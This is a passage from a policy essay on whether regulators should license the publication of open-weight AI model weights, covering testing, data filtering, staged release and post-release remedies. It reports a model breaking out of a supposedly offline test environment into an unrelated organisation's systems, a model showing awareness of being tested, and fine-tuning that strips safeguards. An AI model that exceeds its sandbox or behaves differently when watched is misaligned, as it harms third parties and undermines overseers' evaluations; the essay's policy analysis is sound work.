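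A refusal has a downside only if the developer wanted to publish the model's weights, and most leading American companies don't. The Manhattan Institute says they withhold even their older models, partly because they fear competitors will copy them. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. If he is right about the sums needed, lifting a ban wouldn't be enough to get these models built.

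Regulators may also refuse too often because the public can blame them for harm from a model they approved, but can't see the benefits lost when they refuse one. If an approved model helps thieves empty bank accounts, reporters can find the victims and the official who approved it, but neither a small clinic nor the official will ever know that a refused model would have helped the clinic read its scans. In his order on nuclear licensing, President Trump made much the same complaint about the NRC. But officials can also err the other way under pressure from a company, as NRC officials did when they let the Davis-Besse reactor run past their own deadline. A university group with an open-weight model is likely to suffer most from official caution, because it probably can't make a delay unpleasant for a regulator as a large developer with good lawyers can.

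### The case against licensing

Some critics reject licensing altogether. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this case early, when GPT-4 was among the most advanced models, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the law, and that governments would have to watch data centres ever more closely to catch them as training became cheaper. Licensing would therefore "at most, buy a few years of time", they wrote. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, could be trained for less than $1 million.

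Kapoor and Narayanan were discussing licences to build models. A licence to publish them is easier to enforce, because a developer can hide training but not a public release. The leading open-weight models also come from a handful of well-known companies, but most of those are in China, which makes enforcement harder for the US government. Kapoor and Narayanan criticised licensing for buying only "a few years", though people who repair software would welcome that much time. Their estimate now looks too generous, since an American refusal alone might buy a few months.

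Their other objection, that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies, is harder to answer. A security flaw in one model would then affect thousands of products, and a job applicant whom that model rated poorly might be rejected everywhere. These companies would also influence what people are allowed to say and what they come to believe, and would gain more power over their regulators. A regulator could spare small developers the paperwork by exempting all but the strongest models, but the strongest models would still stay with the companies rich enough to host them.

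Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, would allow licensing only as a rare exception. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he proposes that model developers answer for testing and release, product builders for what their systems can reach, and users for deliberate misuse. He thinks a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm (mass deaths or something comparable) much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected one to.

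These are the right two questions, and the second is about L. But an attacker who downloads the weights and builds his own hacking tool is both the product builder and the user, so no responsible company is left to carry the later duties. Buytaert compares AI with cars, which the government regulates through separate rules for makers and drivers. Carmakers can recall a faulty car. Drupal's volunteers can tell site owners to install a repair, and the owners want it, but an attacker has no reason to swap his model for a safer one.

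Buytaert's demand for clear evidence is also too strict for an irreversible decision, because some of the evidence will appear only after release. His definition of catastrophe leaves out serious crimes whose harm adds up. In September and October 2026 an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Those breaches are presumably not catastrophic by his definition, but a regulator could reasonably want to prevent a hundred such attacks.

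Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute propose giving American AI companies the antitrust protection they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The schedule would help customers plan, and the protection would give companies a reason, which they now lack, to publish.

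Under the trade, evaluators would still have to make a one-time decision about whether to permit a release that cannot be undone. A promised date could also put pressure on them to pass a model that isn't ready. Tying the schedule to what people can already download would be safer. An American company could publish a model once tests showed that existing open weights were about as dangerous, because the release would then add little risk. Customers would get a slightly old model, but it would probably be cheap and useful.

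Licensing the release of model weights faces a constitutional objection in the United States, where courts are suspicious of any law that requires permission to publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. That seems sensible, since a court could otherwise strike down the scheme just when a regulator needed it.

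Most of these arguments assume that Chinese companies will keep publishing their models' weights. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines what a change would mean for countries that want their own AI. CNAS (2026) saw Beijing's draft export controls that month as a sign of a possible shift away from open weights. Chinese officials had earlier met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the companies' best models, possibly by barring public release.

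If China stopped publishing open models, other countries would lose much more from an American refusal, because they would have no other source of new ones. This is a good argument for American releases, but it doesn't show that a regulator should approve a dangerous one. A refusal would also prevent more harm, because with no Chinese equivalent on the way, L would grow from months to perhaps years.

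China may well keep publishing model weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the draft as a signal that Beijing can shut off the supply, not that it is doing so. China also has a practical reason to continue, because developers around the world help improve the models it publishes, which partly makes up for having fewer chips. Chinese companies also spend much less on AI. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*.

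## The evidence needed before an irreversible release

A regulator that licenses a nuclear plant can leave some questions open until there is data from the plant's operation. An official who permits the publication of a model's weights has to settle such questions beforehand, because nobody can undo the release if problems appear later. The evidence must cover every later user, every change those users make to the model and every tool they connect to it, including tools that don't exist yet.

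Even some publishers of open-weight models accept that these models need a stricter standard than hosted ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the consultancy Concordia AI, advises developers to take precautions at a lower level of capability if they plan to publish the weights. Published weights lack the filters and access rules that prevent some of the harm a hosted model could otherwise cause. How much stricter the standard should be depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do and how well society could cope.

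### What capability tests can rule out

According to Zhang, testers measure a model's dangerous abilities in three main ways. They give the model automated sets of questions and tasks, ask specialists to try to get harmful help from it, and run trials that measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

These methods are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic admitted that even after extensive tests it couldn't confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately well-funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hosted the model, so it could continue monitoring it after launch.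 A regulator deciding whether to permit publication of the model's weights would have had the same doubt, but couldn't have recalled the weights if the model later proved dangerous.

Krueger's claim is too strong when applied to less capable models. A model that can't break into a simple practice network won't break into a well-defended bank, so failure on an easy test is good evidence of safety, at least until somebody improves the model. More capable models pass the easy tests, so the regulator loses this evidence. It can't let people make a biological weapon to test whether a model helps them, for example, so it has to judge from harmless substitute tasks whether the model could help with the dangerous one.

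Proxy tests can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. WMDP-Bio, a popular multiple-choice test, measures knowledge related to biological threats. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but a regulator relying on the raw scores would have overestimated what a model knew.

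Tests that understate a model's risk are more dangerous than tests that overstate it. A model that refuses to answer scores zero even if it knows the answer. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says that Apollo Research found that the first Muse Spark showed awareness of being tested at a higher rate than any model it had tested before. A regulator can compare a hosted model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, but if a model is not hosted before an irreversible release, the regulator has only the test results to rely on when deciding whether to allow it.

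Every test also rests on an assumption about the attacker, which Zhang complains developers often leave unstated. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. For instance, a weekend trial with biology students is little guide to what a funded laboratory could do in two years. A regulator that can revise its decision may start with the most likely attacker and add others later, but one that decides only once has to start with the strongest attacker it hopes to stop and assume that this attacker will alter the model.

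### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

A worst-case modification test measures how dangerous a model becomes once a capable adversary has altered it. OpenAI's researchers ran such a test on gpt-oss before its release in August 2025, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes what they did.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss a good deal further. The researchers then did that training themselves, using OpenAI's best methods on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

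OpenAI's researchers first produced a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused a request and kept its general abilities. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 practice challenges from "capture the flag" contests, in which contestants break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They left out the third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI itself, because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area.

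OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model would reach the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. No single test measures this, so the researchers compared the altered model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already rated below High. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to estimate its marginal risk.

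| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point ahead on one, behind on three | Level or slightly ahead on three, clearly ahead on one |
| Biology, SecureBio's four tests | About level on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Hacking, professional contests | Behind | Not compared |
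| Hacking, five simulated networks | Both solved none without hints | Not compared |

SecureBio is a non-profit organisation that works on biological risks. Its tests came too early to include Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

One of OpenAI's own biology tests best shows why a regulator should test altered copies of a model. The test required long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered version scored above OpenAI's rough estimate for human experts. A regulator that had tested only the release version would have learned nothing about the model's underlying knowledge. The altered model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it for that task.

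Training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Its score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no other technique the researchers tried added more than four points. Most failures came from managing time badly, making mistakes with tools and giving up on promising approaches, which have little to do with security. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a copy of some software for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's live system probably couldn't.

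OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed these tests and concluded that even the altered model didn't reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological abilities of open-weight models, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

This was a serious test, because few attackers could train a model as well as OpenAI can. The researchers altered only their own model, so their main comparison probably understated what other open-weight models could do and overstated what gpt-oss added, which is an error on the side of caution. But they may have understated the risk in other ways, because their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were basic. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although METR, SecureBio and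 other outsiders gave it feedback.

A regulator couldn't simply repeat the method today. It worked because OpenAI had a stronger hosted model that it considered safe enough to use as a baseline. By July 2025, OpenAI was already treating another hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so if a new open-weight model performed as well as that product, the comparison would be a reason to refuse its release. Testers would also have no baseline for a new model that outperformed every model they had studied.

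Comparisons with other open-weight models have a different weakness, which Wallace and colleagues point out themselves. A series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, can reach a dangerous level without any one of them adding much. If each release is allowed to score three points above the best existing open-weight model, ten releases can raise the level by 30 points. A regulator that permits releases because they add little risk therefore also needs a fixed limit that doesn't move when somebody else publishes a stronger model.

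### Resistance to tampering

A worst-case modification test would be easier to pass if attackers couldn't alter the model much. Developers usually add safeguards at the end of training, by teaching a finished model to refuse or suppressing some of its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that further training consistently undoes existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps (small adjustments of the weights) or fewer. Users can also remove safeguards by accident. In the same experiments, further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly disabled one of the best safeguards.

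O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. They searched its training texts for terms related to biological threats, such as names of pathogens. In the stricter version, they dropped every document with at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the main training collection. In the milder version, used for the last part of training, a small AI model checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

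Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats and one on the unfiltered text. The filtered models did about as well on general knowledge and much worse on questions related to biological threats. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge.

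Two newer papers support the approach. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Undoing the filtering took 1.5 to 13 times as much text as undoing a leading method that suppresses knowledge after training. The most precise filter, which removed individual tokens, was the hardest to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting it. To match an unfiltered model on medical articles, their model of a billion weights needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone.

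A regulator should give developers some credit for this, but less than the results seem to justify. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing, so surviving the smaller attack is weak evidence about the larger one. The experimental models were also small. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as the largest in these experiments. The token-level study found that bigger models relearn missing material with less text, relative to the computing power used to train them. Filtering also weakened as models grew, though more slowly than the suppression method did.

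Filtered models can also use dangerous information that somebody gives them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding a safeguard after training helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little, because a person who can find the right passage could simply read it. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a model that can find 50 papers, pick out the relevant ones and explain them to a beginner.

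OpenAI's experience suggests that mild filtering achieves little. The company filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training texts, which cut several biological collections roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose training data hadn't been cut in the same way, and found no clear difference in biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and works poorly on narrow topics and on tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Open-weight models have recently advanced fast in hacking.

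Removing a whole field also limits a model's legitimate uses. A model that knows little about viruses is less useful to a vaccine laboratory, and a hospital wouldn't want one without medical knowledge. A developer could publish only the filtered model and offer the full one as a hosted service to users it has checked.

Filtering also has to happen before training. If a regulator first sees a model when the developer applies to publish it, the developer can't add the filtering without repeating most of the training. The regulator would therefore have to announce well in advance what filtering it will count in an applicant's favour, and developers would have to keep records of what they removed. Casper and colleagues note that the documents published with models often omit how much data the developer filtered out.

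### Allowing for later improvements

People find ways to do more with a model after its weights are published. Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which gpt-oss might become more capable than their tests showed. Somebody could collect better training data, connect the model to specialised hacking software, combine it with other models, organise several copies into a team, or teach it the material that OpenAI had filtered out.

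The finding that extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking ability may already be out of date. In August 2026 Z.ai more than doubled its model's score on one hacking test by fine-tuning alone. Z.ai is a major developer with more skill and probably more computing power than most criminals, and it started from a much stronger model than gpt-oss. But its result shows that regulators shouldn't assume that fine-tuning will always add as little as it did in 2025.

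Running large models is also becoming easier. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers, whereas Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the strongest open-weight models to come mainly from well-funded groups, because serving and altering them takes a lot of computing power. Altering a model that size takes far more equipment than running it, but one group can alter it and share the result with everyone else. On the day of release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software support for training the model further, which is useful to both honest developers and attackers.

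The regulator therefore needs a safety margin between the altered model's score and the level it considers dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at 60% on a hacking test and that OpenAI-style alteration brings a new model to 45%. If earlier open-weight models typically gained 20 points in the year after release through better tools and training, the regulator should refuse this model but could approve one that scored 35%. Future gains may differ from past ones, but past gains are a better starting point than assuming none.

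Other developers will probably publish stronger models eventually, and attackers will then have little reason to keep improving the old one, so the margin only has to cover improvements made before then. Stronger models might take months rather than years to appear, given the gaps between developers that testers measured in 2026. The margin should be larger if a model is far ahead of other open-weight models, or if other developers may stop publishing theirs, because attackers will then keep improving it for longer.

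### How many harmful models a test must catch

A regulator can use this evidence to pass or fail a model, but some harmful models will pass and some good ones will fail. How accurate the test must be depends on how bad these mistakes would be.

Take the earlier example of a release that has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good per period and a 20% chance of doing 60 units of harm, over five periods. A good release is worth 50 in total, and a harmful one costs 300. Suppose the test wrongly fails 10% of good models and catches a share d of harmful ones. If the regulator permits every model that passes, the expected value is:

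0.8 × 0.9 × 50 − 0.2 × (1 − d) × 300 = 36 − 60(1 − d)

Release breaks even when the test catches 40% of harmful models (d = 0.4). If it catches fewer, the regulator would do better to refuse every application. At 40%, passing the test raises the chance that a model is good from 80% to about 86%, which is the confidence an irreversible release needs with these payoffs.

If a harmful release does 600 units of harm per period, it does 3,000 units of harm in total. The expected value becomes 36 − 600(1 − d), where d is the share of harmful models the test catches, so the test must catch at least 94% of them to keep the expected value from being negative.

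The test for a hosted model can be much less accurate. Suppose the model's effects are clear after one period and the regulator can then stop it without further loss. A harmful model that passes the test would do harm for one period instead of five.

| Harm per period from a bad model | Share the test must catch if the developer publishes the weights | Share the test must catch if the regulator can stop the model after one period |
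|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | None |
| 600 | 94% | 70% |

The hosted launch is worthwhile with the smaller harm even if the test fails to catch any problems, but with the larger harm the regulator still needs a good test, because a lot of harm can occur in the first period.

Making the test stricter helps only up to a point, because society loses the benefits of the good models it wrongly fails. If the test fails 30% of good models instead of 10%, it must catch about 53% of harmful models, instead of 40%, to break even in the milder example. In the severe example, the requirement rises only from 94% to about 95%. When the possible harm is very large, a regulator can therefore accept many more false alarms in return for a small improvement in catching harmful models.

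The regulator also has to find out how accurate its test is. If the test catches all of four models already known to be harmful, the regulator can be 95% confident that it catches more than 40% of harmful models. To be equally confident that it catches more than 94%, the regulator would need the test to catch 49 out of 49, and no regulator has 49 such models. A regulator could ask researchers to build deliberately dangerous models on secure computers and hide them among harmless ones, but testers might find planted dangers easier to spot than real ones. For the most severe harms, a regulator may therefore have a good enough test but be unable to show that it is good enough.

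Later improvements in how models are used lower the catch rate further. Suppose a test catches 90% of the models that are dangerous at release, but half of all harmful models become dangerous only later, when somebody invents a better way to use them. If the test catches none of those, it catches 45% of all harmful models. That is just enough in the milder example and far too little in the severe one, even if both kinds of model do the same total harm.

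### Staged release

A developer can collect some of the missing evidence by widening access in steps and publishing the weights last. This puts the economists' two-stage approval into practice.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking skills. Zhang cites this as an example of the rules in developers' own safety policies, under which a model that crosses a high enough danger threshold may not be released to the public at all. Anthropic launched Fable 5 publicly in June, and within three days the government had learned of the Amazon jailbreak.

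The restricted release in April couldn't have revealed that weakness, because it didn't test Fable 5's filters on the public. Each step gives evidence about the product as people use it then, but the product changes at the next step. For a decision about publishing weights, the narrow release may be more informative than the broad one, because skilled users working with few filters come closer to showing what the model can do without filters than millions of people using it behind strong filters. Anthropic hasn't published the weights of either model, so it could act on what it learned at every step.

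Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced the hosted version of the model on 9 July 2026. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that the model had broken into another organisation's systems during a test. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, an outside firm called Irregular was testing the model's hacking skills in an environment that should have had no internet access. A configuration mistake left the connection open, and the model used a security flaw to get into the systems of an organisation that had no part in the test.

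If Meta had published the weights of version 1.1 on launch day, this news would have come after nearly a month of downloads. Because it hadn't, Meta could still change or withdraw the model and reconsider its plans for the next one. The evidence came from a specialist test rather than from customers, so the hosted period helped partly by allowing time for testing. Outside testers need weeks to do their work, and companies need weeks to disclose the findings. A staged release that moves to the next step after ten days would miss much of this evidence.

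Meta didn't slow down much, at least in public. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported on 10 August, five days after the disclosure, that the company had promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. The senator had asked for a timeline of the incident, an account of the safeguards in use and a list of any similar events, all by 7 September. Meta published the weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open.

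Meta says that it gave the model additional safety training and that the model met the thresholds in the company's own safety framework. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the published model is probably version 1.2 with this extra training, which would have lowered its score on a general index of ability by only about one point. But safety training added at the end is the safeguard that further training undoes most easily. The model's documentation recommends that users add more protections around it, but an attacker will ignore this advice.

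The company released some test results with the weights and said that a full evaluation report would follow soon. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers a hosted model that the company could still withdraw, runs to more than 110 pages. A regulator should insist that the full report on an irreversible release be available before anyone can download the weights. The incident involved version 1.1, so it can't establish how the published model would behave. The regulator could also have required Irregular to repeat its test on version 1.2, in a properly sealed environment and on an altered copy.

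Even a long and careful hosted trial misses much of what people could do with a downloaded model, because customers can't alter the weights. They can't train away the model's refusals, teach it material that the developer removed from its training data, or run it without the developer's filters. The people the regulator worries about most may also stay away, since they know that the developer keeps records and can ban them. A trial with little misuse may therefore mean that the model is safe, or only that dangerous users are waiting to download it. The records do show what people tried to do before the filters stopped them, which helps the regulator decide which alterations to test.

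Developers can gather some of the evidence before they release a model's weights. Several let customers fine-tune a hosted model without receiving the weights, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have used such services to show how tampering brings out harmful behaviour. A developer could also give the weights to a few trusted laboratories to test worst-case modifications, if their security is good enough.

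| Step | What the regulator can learn | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, selected users | What skilled people can do with few filters | Yes |
| Hosted, general public | How people try to misuse the model and how well the filters work | Yes |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | How customers' alterations affect the safeguards | Yes |
| Weights for trusted laboratories | How dangerous a skilled team can make an altered copy | Only if no copy leaks |
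| Weights for everyone | What strangers do with altered copies | No |

A developer doesn't need every step for every model. If a model is clearly weaker than those people can already download, the evidence isn't worth the delay. For a model near the dangerous level, the fourth step matters most, because it is the last chance to study altered copies before the public can make them. But a few laboratories can try only a few hundred alterations. Once a popular model has been downloaded millions of times, far more people have the chance to try something the testers hadn't thought of.

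## What a regulator can still do after the weights are out

Suppose a regulator permits a model's release in March, and in June a security company finds an altered copy that writes working attacks on hospital equipment. The regulator can't recall the model, but it can still give orders to the developer, download sites, cloud companies, businesses that use the model and individual users.

### The developer

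The regulator could order the developer to warn the public and to report any further incidents. A warning would let hospitals disconnect the equipment until somebody repairs it. The reports would probably contain little, because the developer can't see what people do with their own copies. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signs it could watch for, such as abuse of similar hosted models and altered versions posted publicly. A developer that also hosts the model might notice a new kind of misuse there and guess that others are trying it on downloaded copies. But it would learn nothing about an attacker who works alone on a disconnected machine.

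The regulator could also order the developer to publish a safer version. When a developer repairs a hosted model, every user gets the repair at once. Tse and colleagues point out that a repair to an open-weight model works only if users choose to adopt it. Even honest users may be slow to switch, because a company that has fine-tuned the old weights would have to repeat that work on the new ones.

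Fines and conditions on the developer's next model have more force. A company like Meta, which wants to release more models and also offers hosted ones, has much more to lose than a university group with no second model planned. But punishing every developer that reports a problem harshly would discourage developers from looking for problems. A regulator would do better to save its harshest penalties for developers that hide problems they know about.

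An American regulator has little power over a Chinese developer. MacCarthy (2026) proposes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* making compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market. That could matter to a developer that sells a hosted service in the United States, but it matters less to one whose model Americans download, unless the government can also stop the downloads.

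### Download sites, and a model that Microsoft withdrew

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, a model that turns a script into a long recording with up to four speakers and can imitate a real person's voice from a sample. Eleven days later the company removed the code because it had found people using the tool in ways that didn't fit its stated purpose, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). The same day it took down the weights of the larger of the model's two versions.

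Somebody had uploaded a full copy of that larger version the day before. Microsoft removed the original from Hugging Face, but AEmotion Studio still offers a copy there in *VibeVoice*, a collection for users of the studio's software. The studio also restored the missing code, using a version that other programmers maintain. Those programmers want to preserve the code and have added unofficial tools for fine-tuning, according to the notice on brenth82's *VibeVoice*, a copy of their version. Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, a standard copyright licence that lets people copy and share software freely. AEmotion Studio says the licence remains in force, so these people are probably acting legally. Microsoft's own page still links to the weights of the smaller version.

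In December 2025 Microsoft published a different voice model, for live speech. AEmotion Studio reports that it comes with 25 ready-made voices but lacks the component users would need to create new ones. Withholding that component before release seems to have limited what people can do with the model, whereas removing VibeVoice-TTS after release did not limit what people can do with it. But the studio offers both models, so anyone who wants to imitate a particular person can use the older one.

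Microsoft's withdrawal of its own VibeVoice files is only weak evidence of what a legal ban would do, because no authority ordered Hugging Face to remove the other copies. A regulator could order a download site to delete a model and all its altered versions, watch for new uploads, and check who is downloading similar models.

Hugging Face already removes some models voluntarily, with uneven results. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In early October it took down one that its creator had openly marketed for cyberattacks. Similar models from the same creator stayed up, and users could download one of them just by accepting some conditions. The site's policy prohibits models designed for breaking into computers, but people also remove safeguards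 for innocent reasons. Hugging Face therefore has to judge what a model is for, and an uploader can make that harder by writing a blander description.

An order that named a model and covered every version of it would avoid the question of purpose, but the site would then have to recognise those versions. Tse and colleagues describe methods for tracing an altered model to its original and for marking weights so that copies remain recognisable, but someone who makes an effort can defeat both.

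Ordering Hugging Face to remove a dangerous model would still have some value, because it would make the model harder to get for people who can use it but couldn't produce it. Alan Woodward, a security researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, accepts that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and giving everyone the result. An order wouldn't stop people who already have the file, or who get it through BitTorrent or a foreign site. A regulator also shouldn't expect Hugging Face to do much more than it is ordered to do. Nvidia, which has bought Hugging Face, sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and MacCarthy reports that Nvidia helped lead a campaign in defence of such models.

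### Cloud companies

Some cloud companies run an open-weight model themselves and sell its answers. A regulator's order to such a company works much like an order to the developer of a hosted model, except that it covers only that company's copy.

Cloud companies also rent out computers on which customers can install whatever they like. The company knows who pays and how many chips they use, but it may not know which model they run unless it inspects the machines. Banks and hospitals would object to inspections, since they often choose open-weight models for privacy. A regulator could require cloud companies to check customers' identities and report suspicious customers, but it would struggle to enforce a ban on a particular model against a customer who renames the file.

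*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) opposes export controls as a remedy for misuse and argues that the firms that provide access to models are often best positioned to address it. That seems right for firms that run the model themselves, but much less so for those that only rent out machines.

American authority over cloud computing also has gaps. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that sales to companies operating inside the United States don't count as exports, even if the buyer is a subsidiary of a foreign company. The House's remote access bill, RASA, is meant to close such gaps. But the Carnegie Endowment also lists some benefits of leaving that access open, including being able to see what Chinese technology companies are doing. If a customer moves to a foreign cloud, the United States loses that ability and the chance to cut the customer off later. The Commerce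 Department's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips gave up some of those benefits for tighter control.

### Businesses and individual users

A regulator could order businesses to stop using the model, to put filters around it, or to test any versions they have modified. Hospitals and banks already answer to inspectors and have strong reasons to comply. Such an order would help most against accidents. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products rest on a few open-weight models, one unrepaired flaw can cause failures in all of them. If the March release gives dangerous advice about drug doses, a health regulator can get most hospitals to stop using it within weeks.

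The same order does almost nothing to stop attackers. In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, opposed the idea, although his company, Anthropic, competes with those models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he argues that whether American businesses use the models doesn't affect that risk. A ban on business use is the wrong response to that risk and to crime, but it could still be appropriate for a faulty product.

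The state can punish individuals for harmful acts or forbid them to have the model's weights. Breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime, so the police can arrest the attacker if they find him, though usually after the attack. Forbidding possession could in principle prevent the attack, but enforcing the ban would require finding a file on a private computer that may never connect to the internet. Governments accept that kind of policing for images of child abuse. They would find it much harder to justify for a file that thousands of people had lawfully downloaded to help them write software.

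### Why export law stops at publication

US export rules generally don't cover technology that its owner has "published", meaning released to the public without restrictions on passing it on. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created an export category for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the category excluded any model whose weights were published in this sense, including the well-known open-weight families.

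The exclusion let a developer end the government's authority over a model by publishing its weights. Sending the weights of a very large hosted model to one customer in another country could require a licence, but posting the same file publicly would have taken it out of the controlled category. The exclusion had some logic, because an export licence controls who receives something, and refusing one has no effect once everyone can get the file. But it also gave developers who dislike licensing a reason to publish.

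One developer's release could also lift controls on other companies' models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the January 2025 rule exempted the weights of closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even those above the computing threshold. This followed the logic of marginal risk, but it also meant that a Chinese company could loosen American controls on American models by publishing the weights of a stronger one. The department dropped the category in November 2026.

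A law that let a regulator refuse publication would therefore need its own legal basis, separate from export rules, which stop applying once the weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, places that many users have to pass through. Advanced chips look like the best candidate, because a large model needs expensive hardware that can't be freely copied as the weights can.

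Export controls on models look worse than export controls on chips. Just Security argues that controls on models would force developers to check every recipient, which would destroy open access, and would do little about misuse in the United States. Controls on chips avoid the harm to open access, but they also do little about domestic misuse, because an American criminal can buy or rent chips without exporting anything.

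### Would a ban stop only the law-abiding?

MacCarthy wants the government to ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that, contrary to the common view, the ban could be enforced. Attackers would have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. The banned models would go underground, and ordinary companies and users wouldn't want to use them there.

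MacCarthy quotes the opposite view from the AI reporter Tony Peng, who thinks copies spread around the world within minutes of publication, so a ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers while attackers abroad downloaded the model anyway. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about guns, and that governments have banned those with good results. But a gun ban can remove guns because police can collect them and, unlike model weights, they can't be copied for free.

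Who is right depends a good deal on the size of the model.

| Who receives the order | Small model on a personal computer | Large model that needs a data centre |
|---|---|---|
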